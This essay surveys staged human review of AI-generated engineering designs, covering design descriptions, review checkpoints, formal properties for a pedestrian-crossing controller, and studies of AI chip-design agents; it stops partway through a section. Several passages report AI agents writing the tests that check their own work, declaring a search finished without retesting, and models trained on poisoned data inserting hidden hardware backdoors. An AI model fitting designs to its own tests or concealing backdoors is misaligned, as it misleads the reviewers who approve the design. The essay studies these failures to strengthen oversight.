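# Staged Human Oversight of AI-Generated Engineering Designs

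## Design stages and what a review checkpoint consists of

Staged human oversight means that people review an engineering design at several points during its development, and work does not continue until they have given their judgment. The practice is older than artificial intelligence, and chip makers, space agencies and defence departments all use it on designs made by people. It matters more now because AI systems produce circuits, structures and machine parts from a short written requirement, and can generate more design detail than an engineer has time to read. The problems a reviewer can catch then depend a good deal on which description of the design they receive.

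### Three descriptions of one design

A *behavioural description* states what a design must do without specifying its parts. A *structural description* lists the parts and the connections between them. A *physical description* gives the geometry, materials and positions needed to build the design.

*Silicon compilation* (Gajski, Dutt and Pangrle, 1987), a technical report on software that generates chip layouts, gives behavioural, structural and physical descriptions of a small circuit with two inputs, a and b, and one output, x. The behavioural description is x = a′b + ab′ after 30 nanoseconds, where the prime mark means "not". When the inputs become different, x becomes one after 30 nanoseconds, and when they become equal, x becomes zero after the same delay. This description doesn't specify how to build the circuit. Suppose the designer has only two-input NAND gates, which output zero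 only when both inputs are one, and each gate has a delay of at most 10 nanoseconds. One possible structural description uses four of these gates, with three on the longest path, for a maximum delay of exactly 30 nanoseconds. The physical description assigns each gate and connection a place on the chip.

Many structures can implement one behaviour, and deriving the behaviour from a structure is awkward. A designer who derives it from the four gates gets x = ((a(ab)′)′(b(ab)′)′)′. This expression is logically the same function and works well for simulation, but Gajski and colleagues warn that it makes redesign under new rules almost impossible. It is also much harder for a person to recognise as "a and b differ".

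*New VLSI Tools* (Gajski and Kuhn, 1983) presents the three descriptions as the arms of a Y, now known as the Gajski–Kuhn chart or Y-chart. *A model of design representation and synthesis* (Walker and Thomas, 1985) refined the chart. Rings around the centre mark levels of detail, with the most abstract on the outside. *Gajski-Kuhn Y-chart* (Griffin, 2009) calls the move from behaviour to structure "synthesis" and the move from structure to physical form "layout synthesis".

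| Level | Behavioural | Structural | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | What the whole system does | Processors, memories, switches | Division into boards and cabinets |
| Algorithm | Data structures and the order of operations on them | Data paths, control units, data storage | Floorplan |
| Register transfer | Movements of data between registers in each state | Arithmetic units, registers, memories | Layout of modules |
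| Logic | Boolean expressions | Gates and flip-flops (one-bit stores) | Layout of cells |
| Circuit | Differential equations | Transistors, resistors, capacitors | Layout of transistors |

The lower physical entries are labels from Griffin's drawing, the *Gajski-Kuhn Y-chart*. Most of the other entries come from Gajski and colleagues, who add that the rings do not line up perfectly because one floorplan may correspond to several levels on the other arms.

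People were already arguing in 1983 about how much design work to leave to software. Gajski and Kuhn described one school that held that the human designer should make every decision and use the computer as efficient paper and pencil. They credited this approach with high-quality designs but called the human designer slow and error-prone.

### From specification to tape-out

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design software, divides a chip project into thirteen stages, from planning to volume production. The project starts with a *specification*, the written requirements, which include targets for performance, power, area and cost. Architects then split the chip into blocks and decide how much data must pass between them.

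Next, engineers write *register-transfer level* (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between storage elements on each clock tick. *From Code to Silicon*, Reddi and Tschand's primer for a university course, gives the example of an eight-bit counter. At every rising edge of the clock, the register loads zero if the reset signal is on, and otherwise loads its current value plus one. The code is short enough to read as a description of behaviour, but it also commits the designer to an eight-bit register. RTL therefore belongs on two arms of the Y, and a reviewer can read it both for what the chip does and for what it contains.

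Testing the RTL is the largest job in many projects; Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70% of total effort. Once the tests have covered enough and no serious bug remains open, the team freezes the code. Synthesis software then turns the code into a *netlist*, a list of components and their connections, using gates from a library that the foundry (the chip factory) supplies. According to Reddi and Tschand, the same RTL can yield billions of different netlists, because the software trades speed against area and power at every step. To guard against errors in this translation, teams run an *equivalence check*, a proof by software that two descriptions compute the same thing, and repeat it after each later transformation.

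Placement and routing software gives every gate a position and every connection a wire. The result is the *layout*, the geometric pattern for each layer of the chip, usually stored in a GDSII file. Before *tape-out*, the release of the finished layout for manufacture, engineers check the layout against the netlist, limits on timing and power, and the foundry's geometric rules, which fill manuals of more than 1,000 pages for advanced processes. Errors found after tape-out are expensive because one set of advanced masks, the stencils for printing the layers, costs tens of millions of dollars, and a corrected version delays the chip by months.

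Each form of the design needs its own kind of check. *Circuit and System Representation*, a lecture from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, pairs RTL and gates with simulation, transistors with timing simulation, and layout rectangles with design-rule checking.

### Machines, structures and the big engineering reviews

John Gero's function–behaviour–structure model dates from 1990, and Gero's own page, *design ontologies*, lists civil and mechanical engineering among the fields that use it. *An Ontological Basis for Design Methods* (Kannengiesser, 2009) defines function as what an artefact is for, behaviour as what it does, and structure as what it consists of. A footbridge's function is to get people over a road, its behaviour includes how far it sags under a crowd, and its structure includes its beams, joints, dimensions and steel.

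The terms do not correspond exactly to those of the Y-chart. Gero's "structure" includes both geometry and material, so it covers what a chip designer would call the physical description, and the Y-chart has no arm for purpose. Kannengiesser also holds that function and structure have no direct relationship. People connect them through behaviour, which they derive from the structure using physical laws or rules of thumb. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a drawing alone whether the footbridge will serve its purpose, because somebody first has to work out how it behaves.

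Large engineering projects also hold formal reviews in a fixed sequence. Under NASA's systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, a project brings settled requirements to the System Requirements Review, a preliminary design to the Preliminary Design Review, and a detailed design to the Critical Design Review. The US defence sequence, described in the Defense Acquisition University's guidance *Technical Reviews and Audits*, is similar but adds a System Functional Review after the requirements review to judge whether the functional requirements satisfy the users' needs.

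These reviews correspond only loosely to chip levels, because they track how complete a design is, while the arms of the Y separate kinds of description. The preliminary and critical reviews both cover parts and physical form, but the preliminary review covers them in outline and the critical review in detail.

Designers also move back and forth between stages. *A Model of the Mechanical Design Process Based on Empirical Data* (Ullman, Dietterich and Stauffer, 1988) analysed recordings of five mechanical designers and modelled their work as the gradual refining and patching of an initial concept. The sample is small, but chip teams work in much the same way. Wong and colleagues describe architects who sketch a floorplan before anyone has written RTL, and engineers who return to earlier work when the layout fails timing. Some newer tools run synthesis, placement and routing in a single engine,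 and some AI systems omit the intermediate descriptions.

An undated draft from Xerox PARC, a corporate research laboratory, goes further and calls the Y-chart's decomposition artificial. It argues that the structural solution shapes the problem statement so closely that separating the two brings no benefit and slows the work. That may well be true of how designers think, but it is a weaker objection to giving reviewers separate descriptions, since a reviewer can use a clear statement of behaviour even if the designer wrote it last.

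### A pedestrian crossing as an example

A small invented design makes the differences concrete: the controller of a pedestrian crossing, with a separate monitor that watches the lights.

*Behaviour.* Vehicles normally have green. After a pedestrian presses the button, vehicles get amber for three seconds and then red. One second later, pedestrians get green for seven seconds and then red. Vehicles get green again eight seconds after that, so that people have time to finish crossing. Vehicle green and pedestrian green must never be on together. If they are, the monitor must take over within half a second, turn off the other lights and flash the vehicle amber until a technician resets the system.

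*Structure.* A push button feeds the controller, which contains a timer and a register for the current stage of the cycle. The controller drives one electronic switch per lamp. Sensors on the lamp circuits feed the monitor. The monitor operates a relay that disconnects the controller's switches from the lamps and connects a flasher to the amber vehicle lamp.

*Physical form.* The controller and the monitor are two circuit boards in a steel roadside cabinet, with the relay and the flasher on a panel below them. Drawings specify the copper tracks on each board, the spacing of the terminals, the cable routes to the signal posts, and the height and angle of every lamp.

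### The parts of a checkpoint

A *review checkpoint* is a point at which work stops until a named reviewer has judged a specified part of the design against stated criteria. A progress meeting is not a checkpoint if work continues regardless.

A review has to cover a specific version of a specific item, such as the fourth issue of the crossing's wiring list. NASA expects documents that will be frozen at a review to be at least final drafts before it starts. For complex systems, DAU describes reviewing one element at a time and then holding a summary review of the whole, because no partial review can provide an analysis of the integrated system.

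The item under review comes with evidence, such as calculations, test results and proofs. The amount of evidence can mislead reviewers. Wong and colleagues distinguish code coverage, which measures how much of the RTL the tests have exercised, from functional coverage, which measures whether the tests tried the situations the engineers care about. Tests could run every line of the crossing's code without ever including a second press of the button halfway through the cycle.

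Entrance criteria determine whether a design is ready for review, and success criteria determine whether it passes. Both NASA and DAU tie the timing of a review to the entrance criteria, so it takes place when the design is ready rather than on a fixed date. For the crossing's behaviour, one success criterion might be a proof that no sequence of button presses can turn on both green lights at the same time.

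In the defence guidance, a chairperson judges whether the design meets the criteria. The chairperson may be the programme manager, who must also keep the programme on schedule. DAU acknowledges that contract incentives often depend on completing a review, which gives some participants a strong reason to declare it complete early. NASA's engineering technical authorities, who must agree to how problems raised in a review are handled, receive their funding from outside the project. This removes one source of pressure but does not ensure that they have the time or skill to find faults.

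A reviewer also needs the power to approve the item, require amendments, return it for rework, or stop the project. In its dealings with contractors, NASA distinguishes "insight", which is monitoring, from "oversight", which is exercising authority. By that standard, a reviewer who may only comment has only insight. Approval can be firm or conditional. DAU advises participants to close all action items before a review is called complete, whereas NASA accepts an adequate and timely plan for closing some of them. NASA's rule keeps a project moving but lets known problems carry over into the next stage, where somebody has to keep track of them.

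The last step is the freeze. After a successful review, the item becomes a *baseline*, an agreed version that people can change only through formal approval. NASA notes that a baseline need not be fully mature. In chip design, any change after the RTL freeze requires an engineering change order, fresh verification and another equivalence check. Without a freeze, an engineer or an AI system could rewrite the crossing's wiring list the day after its approval, and the approval would no longer cover the current design.

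### Verification, validation and live supervision

*Verification* checks that a design meets its specification, while *validation* checks that the specification and the design serve the real need. An engineer who confirms that the crossing's clearance interval lasts the specified eight seconds is verifying the design. This doesn't show whether eight seconds is enough for the people who cross there, which is a question for validation.

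NASA defines the two terms in nearly the same way: verification checks a product against its requirements, and validation checks it against stakeholders' expectations in the environment where they will use it. Validation can start before design, when NASA has its teams check the requirements themselves for clarity, completeness and consistency. In chip making, however, "post-silicon validation" means testing and debugging manufactured chips, and much of that work is verification in the stricter sense.

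Verification by simulation shows only that the design works for the inputs somebody chose to try, as Gajski and colleagues pointed out. Formal proof covers every input for a given property, but Wong and colleagues note that the software runs out of capacity on designs with wide data paths. Teams therefore prove critical properties of selected blocks and simulate the rest.

Reviewing a design is also a different job from supervising a machine at work. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, a critical review of the literature on supervision, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" only for operational measures that act before or during a system's use. They use "oversight" for management and policy measures or those that come after the event, a looser sense than NASA's. They count adversarial testing before deployment as preventive oversight, but add that such oversight ultimately requires control.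 The same is true of design review, since finding a fault in the crossing's wiring list protects nobody until someone changes the wiring.

Design review also allows people more time than live supervision does. Manheim and Homewood give a car's fuel injection as an example of a system too fast for a person to oversee while it runs, but a design reviewer can spend a week on a circuit that acts in microseconds. At the crossing, nobody could watch the lamps day and night and step in within half a second, so the monitor supervises them live, and people review the monitor's design before a technician installs it.

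## Reviewing behaviour: the specification and its tests

The first checkpoint comes before anyone has chosen parts. The reviewer has the specification, the assumptions about where and how the design will operate, the numerical targets it must meet and a test plan. The reviewer often also has a *reference model*, a trusted program that computes the right answer for any input. Mistakes are easy to correct at this stage because only the wording has to change. Later checks are poor at finding them because verification assumes the specification is correct. *Week 13*, an essay on chip verification by Janapa Reddi and Tschand, cites Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected billions of processors. The hardware worked exactly as its designers intended, but their specification did not account for the security weakness.

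### Requirements and unstated assumptions

For each requirement, a reviewer can ask how anybody would know that the design had failed it. At the pedestrian crossing, anyone with a stopwatch can check "walk within 60 seconds of a button press", but "people should not wait too long" sets no limit to check against. It also helps to set the pass marks before there are any results. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a workflow in which an AI system proposed the baseline values for a geometry and the study's human author adopted them. The author also approved the acceptance criteria before seeing any result, and any later change to the criteria produced a new version. This makes it hard to relax a criterion quietly after a disappointing result.

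Assumptions are harder to review because the designer may never have written them down. Gass's 2026 case study, *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making*, follows the electrical design for a house with two outdoor heat pumps. The designer asked an AI tool for wire sizes and circuit breakers. For the larger unit, the manufacturer's label listed a minimum circuit capacity of 22 amperes and a maximum breaker rating of 30. The tool proposed a 25-ampere breaker and 12-gauge copper wire, which Gass says is generally limited to 20 amperes in this use. Some of its answers specified single-pole breakers, although 240-volt equipment of this kind needs two-pole ones. It also chose indoor cable for the outdoor units.

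The tool corrected each point only after the designer raised it. When the designer asked it to justify the wire against the electrical code's tables, it moved to thicker 10-gauge copper. It switched to two-pole breakers once the designer explained the voltage arrangement, and to wet-rated wiring in conduit once the designer mentioned the weather.

Gass attributes the errors to incomplete assumptions rather than bad arithmetic. That can't be the whole explanation, because the tool didn't reliably stay within the manufacturer's limits even though the designer had supplied them. The study covers only one installation and relies on reconstructed dialogue, and its text and table are inconsistent about the first breaker the tool proposed for the smaller unit. It is more useful as a list of things to ask about (voltage, location, weather, the manufacturer's limits, the local code) than as a measure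 of how often such tools make mistakes.

An assumption can also be right when the designer makes it and wrong later. In *AutoEnergyDesign* (2026), AI agents sized the equipment of an energy system by repeated trials. In two runs, the agent tried a 750-kilowatt heat pump with no other heat source, found that it left some cooling demand unmet, and went back to 800 kilowatts. Both agents later added other heat sources but declared the search finished without retesting the smaller pump. Runs with a different model did retest and got down to 700 kilowatts. A reviewer who saw "minimum 800 kilowatts" next to the conditions of the original trial would have had a fair chance of noticing that the minimum was out of date. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), a particle-detector study that a human expert carried out with an AI system, similarly judges that the AI would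 not have questioned its own initial assumptions.

The written assumptions for the crossing should cover the slowest walking speed, a button that sticks down, and what pedestrians see after the monitor has taken over.

### Simulation and coverage

Once the requirements are settled, the reviewer examines how designs will be tested against them. In simulation against a reference model, software feeds the same inputs to the design and the model and reports any difference. For a processor, the model is usually an *instruction-set simulator*, a program that carries out each instruction as the manual defines it. Even if the design and the model agree on every program tested, the model may be wrong, and the comparison doesn't test qualities that the model leaves out, such as speed.

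Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. Janapa Reddi and Tschand conservatively estimate that a simple 32-bit processor has 2^10,000 states. Running a billion tests a second since the universe began would have covered about 2^88 of them.

Functional coverage helps a reviewer see where the sample is thin. A coverage target for the crossing might require a button press in every stage of its cycle, from vehicle green to the clearance interval. But a team can measure coverage only of the cases it has thought of. Intel's 1994 Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong because of a fault in a lookup table. According to Janapa Reddi and Tschand, ordinary coverage measures missed the fault because no one knew to look for those inputs, and it cost Intel $475 million.

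Reviewers should also ask which checks the team has switched off. *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) describes tests of an open-source graphics processor. Two built-in checks on a counter kept firing while the team was trying to get the simulation to run, so the team rewrote them to skip whenever their inputs were unknown. The workaround stayed for months, until the team restored the original check, traced the alarm to its cause and found a defect in the design.

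### Two rules for the crossing

In formal verification, an engineer writes a *formal property*, a rule in a language that software can interpret. Instead of testing a sample of inputs, a proof tool then tries to show that no sequence of inputs can break the rule, or to find a sequence that does.

For the crossing, let V(t) mean that vehicles have green at second t, W(t) that pedestrians have green, and B(t) that someone presses the button. The two rules are:

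- *No conflict:* for every t, not (V(t) and W(t)).
- *Sixty seconds:* for every t, if B(t), then W(t + k) for some whole number k from 0 to 60.

In SystemVerilog, a language that chip teams use for such properties, and with a clock that ticks once a second, they become:

```
no_conflict: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
    !(vehicle_green && walk));

sixty_seconds: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
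    press |-> ##[0:60] walk);
```

Both properties apply at every clock tick except during a reset. The symbol `|->` means "if the left side is true, the right side must hold", and `##[0:60]` means "at some tick between now and 60 ticks from now".

A controller that keeps vehicles permanently on green never gives pedestrians green, so the two greens are never on together and the proof of the no-conflict rule succeeds. Any simulation that checked only this rule would also pass. The controller meets the only written requirement even though the crossing is useless. Under the sixty-second rule, the proof tool returns a counterexample in which a pedestrian presses the button at second 0 and gets no green up to second 60.

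A real controller is more likely to have a subtler fault. Suppose it reads the button only while vehicles have green. Someone presses at second 0 and gets pedestrian green from second 4 to second 11. Another person presses at second 13, during the clearance interval. The controller ignores the press, vehicles get green at second 19, and if nobody presses again, that person is still waiting at second 73. A simulation with a single press wouldn't reveal this. The proof tool finds the fault without anyone having to think of this case, because it checks every possible timing. It can do so here because a controller with five stages, a short timer and one stored press has only a few hundred states.

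The rule also needs its deadline. If it said only that a press must "eventually" lead to pedestrian green, no finite test could show a violation, because the green might still come after the test ended.

| Controller | No conflict | Sixty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles always have green | Holds | Fails |
| Ignores presses during the clearance interval | Holds | Fails |
| Pedestrians always have green | Holds | Holds |
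| Pedestrian green lasts one second | Holds | Holds |
| Intended cycle, no fault | Holds | Holds |

So the two rules still allow a crossing that never lets a car through. The reviewer needs more rules, for the return of vehicle green and for the seven seconds of pedestrian green. After a conflict, the monitor turns off the pedestrian lamps until a technician resets the system, so even a correct design then breaks the sixty-second rule. Somebody has to write that exception into the rule and add another rule for when the monitor may take over. Otherwise, a controller that triggers the monitor at power-up would satisfy every rule.

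Processor teams have the same problem, since a processor that freezes never gives a wrong answer. *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors* lists a check for deadlock, a state in which the processor cannot make progress, alongside proofs that the processor follows its instruction set. There is some evidence that the extra effort is worthwhile. RISC-V International, the body behind the open RISC-V instruction set, carries an account of formal checks on an open processor core that found bugs simulation alone would have missed, although the account also promotes the tool vendor.

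A reviewer has to read the properties as carefully as the requirements. Two of Janapa Reddi and Tschand's translations look reasonable at a glance but don't fully match the English. They translate "every request must eventually get a response" into a property that requires a response within 1 to 16 clock ticks, a deadline that isn't in the English sentence. Their property for "the queue should never overflow" requires the item count to equal the queue's capacity whenever something writes to a full queue. A design that overwrote a stored item and left the count unchanged would satisfy it.

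### Design Conductor

In March 2026, the chip-design start-up Verkor reported in *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) that its AI agent had turned a 219-word requirements document into several versions of a complete processor core in 12 hours. The core had to carry out the basic 32-bit RISC-V instructions plus multiplication. Verkor also gave the agent the RISC-V manuals, compiler tools and Spike, an instruction-set simulator. The resulting core, VerCore, had a finished layout that met timing at 1.48 GHz.

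The 219 words mix several kinds of requirement. Verkor fixed part of the structure by requiring a five-stage pipeline, which works on several instructions at once, and registers built from flip-flops. It stated the assumption that input signals from outside the design would arrive 70% of the way through each clock cycle. For performance, it set a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction and a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz.

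The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it itself, and tested each module before joining them. It then built a test that ran compiled programs on the new core and compared the core's register contents and memory traffic with Spike's. In one run the third register write didn't match. Spike wrote the hexadecimal value 3224 to register 2, whereas the core wrote 300c to register 5. The agent traced the error to a jump instruction. The core had already fetched the instruction after the jump and failed to discard it. Comparison with a reference model is very good for catching this sort of mistake, because it shows exactly where the core's behaviour first differs from the model's.

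Comparing the processor's answers with Spike's doesn't reveal whether it is slow. When Verkor left out the line limiting cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches and at passing results between instructions. At 1.48 GHz, 1.5 cycles per instruction gives just under a billion instructions a second. At three cycles the rate would halve, and every answer would still match Spike's. With the line in place, the agent added a cycle counter to its test to check that the design met the target. The document also told the agent to maximise its score on CoreMark, a processor benchmark, so a general instruction to be fast apparently wasn't enough without a numerical limit. Krishna and colleagues don't say how often the slow designs appeared. They conclude that the specification has to be tight and measurable, and that experienced architects still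 need to guide the agent.

All of this comes from a company's report on its own product. The layout uses ASAP7, a research process kit that no factory uses to make chips, and Verkor has reported no manufactured chip. In a July press release, Embedder and Verkor (2026) call a version on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure) "fully operational", but they still give 1.48 GHz as a simulation figure. Elektroniktidningen's *En AI har designat en Riscfemma*, a Swedish trade-press article, contrasts the phrase "Linux-capable" in Verkor's title with the basic core that Verkor requested. The 219-word specification does not mention the interrupts and privileged modes that an operating system normally relies on, and Verkor names no test that started Linux.

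Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of VerCore. The closest thing is a separate attempt at the same task. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu (2026) used a publicly available model on one workstation to design a similar core, without multiplication, that reached 1.55 GHz with the same process kit. The core passed all 40 of the standard RISC-V tests Hsu ran. Hsu's result makes Verkor's clock rate more believable but does not show whether VerCore is correct.

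In May 2026 Verkor described a rebuilt agent that uses newer models. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presents four designs. The largest, VerTQ, took 80 hours and is an accelerator for a method of compressing a language model's working memory. The agent now writes its own specifications from a looser description, so the first document the reviewer reads may be AI-generated.

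The checks were extensive for small units, with 918,000 test cases for a floating-point adder and about 100,000 random ones for an encryption core. They were less extensive for the complete system. Because simulation servers were scarce, the only test through all 36 layers of a language model used a context of 64 tokens (word fragments). Krishna and colleagues say a larger facility would allow contexts of, for example, 32,000 tokens. VerTQ's arithmetic also differed slightly from the reference model's by design, so the agent had to investigate each discrepancy. Most were acceptable trade-offs between accuracy and cost, but the agent found a real fault in the unit that computes exponentials.

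A specification reviewer would also have had questions about the instructions. Verkor told the agent not to build any error handling into VerTQ, yet says the chip is intended for cars, drones and robots, so a design could meet the instructions in full and still be unfit for a car. For the encryption core, Verkor asked for "counter mode", which encrypts a running counter and combines the result with the data. But the reference it reports is the plain block cipher, so a reviewer would want to know which test covered the rest of counter mode.

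Krishna and colleagues say human review is the major bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for people to think through the limits on power, performance and area in advance, which makes the specification even more important.

### Who writes the tests

Suppose an agent takes "walk within 60 seconds of a button press" to cover only presses made while vehicles have green. It builds a controller that ignores presses during the clearance interval, then writes tests based on the same reading. Every simulated press comes while vehicles have green, so every test passes. More tests from the same agent would add little, because it misunderstood the requirement.

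Janapa Reddi and Tschand call this circular verification. Chip companies have traditionally had one group write the design and another write the checks, so that if one group misunderstands something, the other may catch it. That protection weakens if one language model produces both, or if two models trained on similar data do. Janapa Reddi and Tschand argue this without measuring it, but a mistake in a human-written proof illustrates the problem. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) translated the RISC-V manual into formal definitions and proved results about them. Such proofs hold even when the definitions don't match the manual. Running the official RISC-V tests, which other people had written, exposed several such errors. In one, the definitions always wrote to a control register, although the manual forbids the write in a particular case.

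Design Conductor's tests were partly independent of its agent. Other people wrote Spike, so comparing the core with it could expose the agent's misreadings of the instruction set. However, the agent wrote the code that makes this comparison, and nobody else had written a check on speed until Verkor put a speed figure in the requirements. One line of the agent's proposal suppresses writes to register zero to keep them out of the comparison. This is harmless because register zero always holds zero, but a reviewer should look at every place where an agent has fitted a design to its own test.

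Several arrangements can make the checks more independent. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals and approved the work. In some configurations, a GPT or Claude model set the verification conditions and acceptance criteria, and a Qwen model from a different developer wrote the code. *VSpector* (2026) checks processor code directly against the official RISC-V documents, so it doesn't rely on a simulator. Neither arrangement guarantees independence, because different models may share training data and two careful readers can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

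Krishna and colleagues expect design teams to do verification work earlier, so that the agent has a system-level test before it starts. For the crossing, this could be as simple as a traffic engineer writing the no-conflict and sixty-second rules, with their exceptions, in a file that the agent can run but not edit.

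## Reviewing structure: parts, connections and design code

Once an agent has produced a design to satisfy the rules, the reviewer receives a list of parts and connections or, for a chip, the RTL. Some faults become visible only at this stage because they come from how the agent chose to build the design.

Suppose an agent stores the stage of the crossing's cycle in five one-bit registers, one per stage, so that exactly one should be on at any time. Five bits have 32 combinations, and the behavioural description covers five of them. A reviewer can ask how the controller could enter one of the other 27 and whether it could leave. Engineers call a state with no exit a *dead state*. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a literature review named after one of the main RTL languages, describes a tool that looks up remedies for dead states while a model writes this kind of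 controller.

The parts list also shows whether redundancy is real. If the crossing's controller and monitor draw power from the same supply, one blown fuse can disable both, even though the design would pass every test run with the supply working.

Splitting a design into modules lets the reviewer check one at a time, but faults then tend to appear in the connections between them. Two modules can each be correct in isolation but use different widths for the same number or different meanings for the same code.

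It helps to ask which requirement each part serves. A behavioural test might never reveal a wire from a service connector that skips the clearance interval, because no requirement covers it. The wire could be a harmless leftover from debugging, but the same literature review cites work showing that poisoned training data can lead a model to write hidden backdoors into hardware code.

### Code review and automatic rules

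Software can check a good deal of RTL before a person reads it. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the common rules. For instance, two pieces of code must not drive the same wire, and a module's connections must match its declared ports in name, direction and width. Another rule prohibits incomplete instructions. If the code gives a lamp's value when the button is down but not when it is up, the synthesis software adds an unintended storage element to hold the old value.

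These checks take so little computation that they can run all the time. *ASIC-Agent* (Allam, Mansour and Shalan, 2025) describes a chip-design agent whose environment runs them automatically after every change to a Verilog file, so the agent can't skip them.

Code can have correct syntax and describe a buildable circuit but still be wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a counter that should run from 0 to 9 and then return to 0. The model wrote code that resets the counter once it has reached 10, so it counts one step too far. A reviewer has a fair chance of catching the error by comparing that line with the requirement or by simulating the counter past 9.

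### Two registers and one button

The crossing's controller can fail in a way that neither careful reading nor simulation is likely to reveal. Here are the lines for two of its five stage registers, without the reset:

```
always @(posedge clk) begin
    vehicle_green <= (vehicle_green & ~button) | clearance_over;
    vehicle_amber <= (vehicle_green & button) | (vehicle_amber & ~amber_over);
end
```

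The first and second assignments look right. The first keeps vehicle green on until somebody presses the button, and turns it on again after the clearance interval. The second turns amber on when somebody presses the button during vehicle green, and keeps it on for three seconds.

The formal rules for the crossing used a clock that ticked once a second, but a real board's clock is much faster, perhaps a million ticks a second. A pedestrian can press the button at any instant, and the wires from the button to the two registers differ slightly in length, so the change may reach one register just before a tick and the other just after. At that rate, if the two arrivals are a nanosecond apart, a tick will fall between them in about one press in a thousand.

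| Green register reads | Amber register reads | Stage after the tick |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Not pressed | Vehicle green, then amber one tick later |
| Pressed | Pressed | Amber, as intended |
| Not pressed | Pressed | Green and amber together for one tick, then amber |
| Pressed | Not pressed | None |

In the last row, vehicle green goes off and amber doesn't come on. Each stage can start only when the previous one ends, so no further stage starts and the vehicle lamps stay dark until somebody resets the controller. The monitor doesn't take over because it checks for two greens, and there are none. The behavioural description doesn't include this state or specify how to handle it.

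Ordinary simulation of the RTL can't produce this fault because both lines read the same value of `button` in the simulator at every tick. The proofs of the no-conflict and sixty-second rules use the same simplification.

A *clock-domain check* is the right tool here. It works out which clock governs each signal and reports any signal that enters a register from outside that register's clock. The button has no clock, so the check reports it twice. The usual repair is a *synchroniser*, a pair of registers in a row. The first reads the button and may hover briefly between zero and one. The second reads the first one clock tick later, when it has almost certainly settled, and the rest of the controller reads the second.

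Giving each stage register its own synchroniser would not solve the problem, because one could pick up the press a tick before the other. The reviewer therefore has to check both whether each path has a synchroniser and where the paths meet again. A line that sends the controller to a safe stage whenever no stage register is on would also help, because electrical interference can flip a bit even in a well-synchronised design.

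### What an equivalence check leaves open

The equivalence check extends the approval of the RTL to the netlist, which makes it largely unnecessary to review several million gates by eye.

The software pairs the registers and outputs of the two descriptions. For each pair, it tries to prove that the logic feeding them gives the same result for every input. For example, to compare the small circuit x = a′b + ab′ with a version built from four NAND gates, the software adds an imaginary gate that outputs one whenever the versions differ, then looks for values of a and b that would turn it on. None of the four combinations does, so the versions are equivalent. A real block has far too many combinations to list, so the software rules out a difference by logical deduction instead.

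This is strong evidence that synthesis has not changed the design's function, but the check does not test whether that function was correct. If the crossing's eight-second clearance interval is too short, the RTL and the netlist will both count to eight and the check will pass. It will also pass for the controller with the faulty button, because the netlist contains the same two registers reading the same wire.

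### Faults in AI-written hardware code

Liu and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA gave language models 156 small Verilog problems, with ten attempts at each. The models had no compiler and no chance to correct their answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 90.8% of attempts passing, followed by GPT-5.3 Codex with 89.0%. About 70% of Opus 4.6's failed attempts followed the syntax and design rules and failed only in simulation.

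Extra training on RTL shifted errors in the same direction. For one small model, it cut the share of attempts that failed the syntax and design rules by 58.7 percentage points but raised the share that failed in simulation by 4.4 points. For reviewers, clean-looking code is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the code is correct. Liu and colleagues describe the best scores as a ceiling that more attempts can't raise. That seems too strong, since in their own results, 17 models together solved 150 of the problems while no single model solved more than 148, and newer models have come out since.

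The mistakes may also differ from those a reviewer expects. *EstRTL* (2026) examined code from four older general-purpose models and judged that, on average, 49% of the errors were obvious ones that a human hardware engineer would hardly ever make. Most involved only a line or two. An experienced reviewer who skims the easy parts, as they might with a colleague's code, could miss many of these errors.

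Security faults are much more common. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, built 98 tasks from real open-source chip designs, each in four hardware languages. The specifications described what each module should do but deliberately left out the protections it needed. For example, a module that handles secret data should erase its buffer after use, including after an error, but its output can be correct even if it doesn't.

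The omission is realistic. Yang and colleagues found 283 countermeasures listed in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, all of them in configuration files separate from the functional description. An agent given only the functional description would have to work them out for itself.

Yang and colleagues tested five models from 2026 with extended reasoning switched off. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest model average.

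| Instructions to the model | Functional tests passed | Security tests passed | Both passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional specification only | 73–79% | 14–35% | 8–32% |
| Write a security analysis first | 61–67% | 48–58% | 40–51% |
| Name the relevant type of weakness | 56–64% | 56–64% | 47–54% |

The models could write defensive code when told what the danger was, but they then broke more of the ordinary functions. A reviewer who sends code back with a security comment should therefore have all the functional tests rerun. Yang and colleagues' own method, which matches the specification against a library of known weaknesses before the model revises its code, raised the share passing both functional and security tests to 61.6%.

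*HardSecBench* (2026) used different tasks and found a security pass rate of 44.93% for Verilog. The two results aren't directly comparable, but both are far too low to treat a functional pass as a sign of security. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (Santana, Gyaase and Zheng, 2026) instead used a language model to look for known weaknesses. Each design had a single module, so the study doesn't cover faults between modules.

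### Three processors built by agents

These benchmarks mostly use small modules and leave people out. Three studies of whole processors give a better idea of what people do at this stage.

*Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, December 2025) describes an agent that works from a "blueprint", a structured file that lists every component, its connections and its dependencies. The agent writes each module and a test for it. When a rule check or a test fails, the agent proposes a repair and waits for an engineer to approve it. After a set number of attempts, such as three, the engineer can edit the code directly. The same procedure applies when the agent joins the modules.

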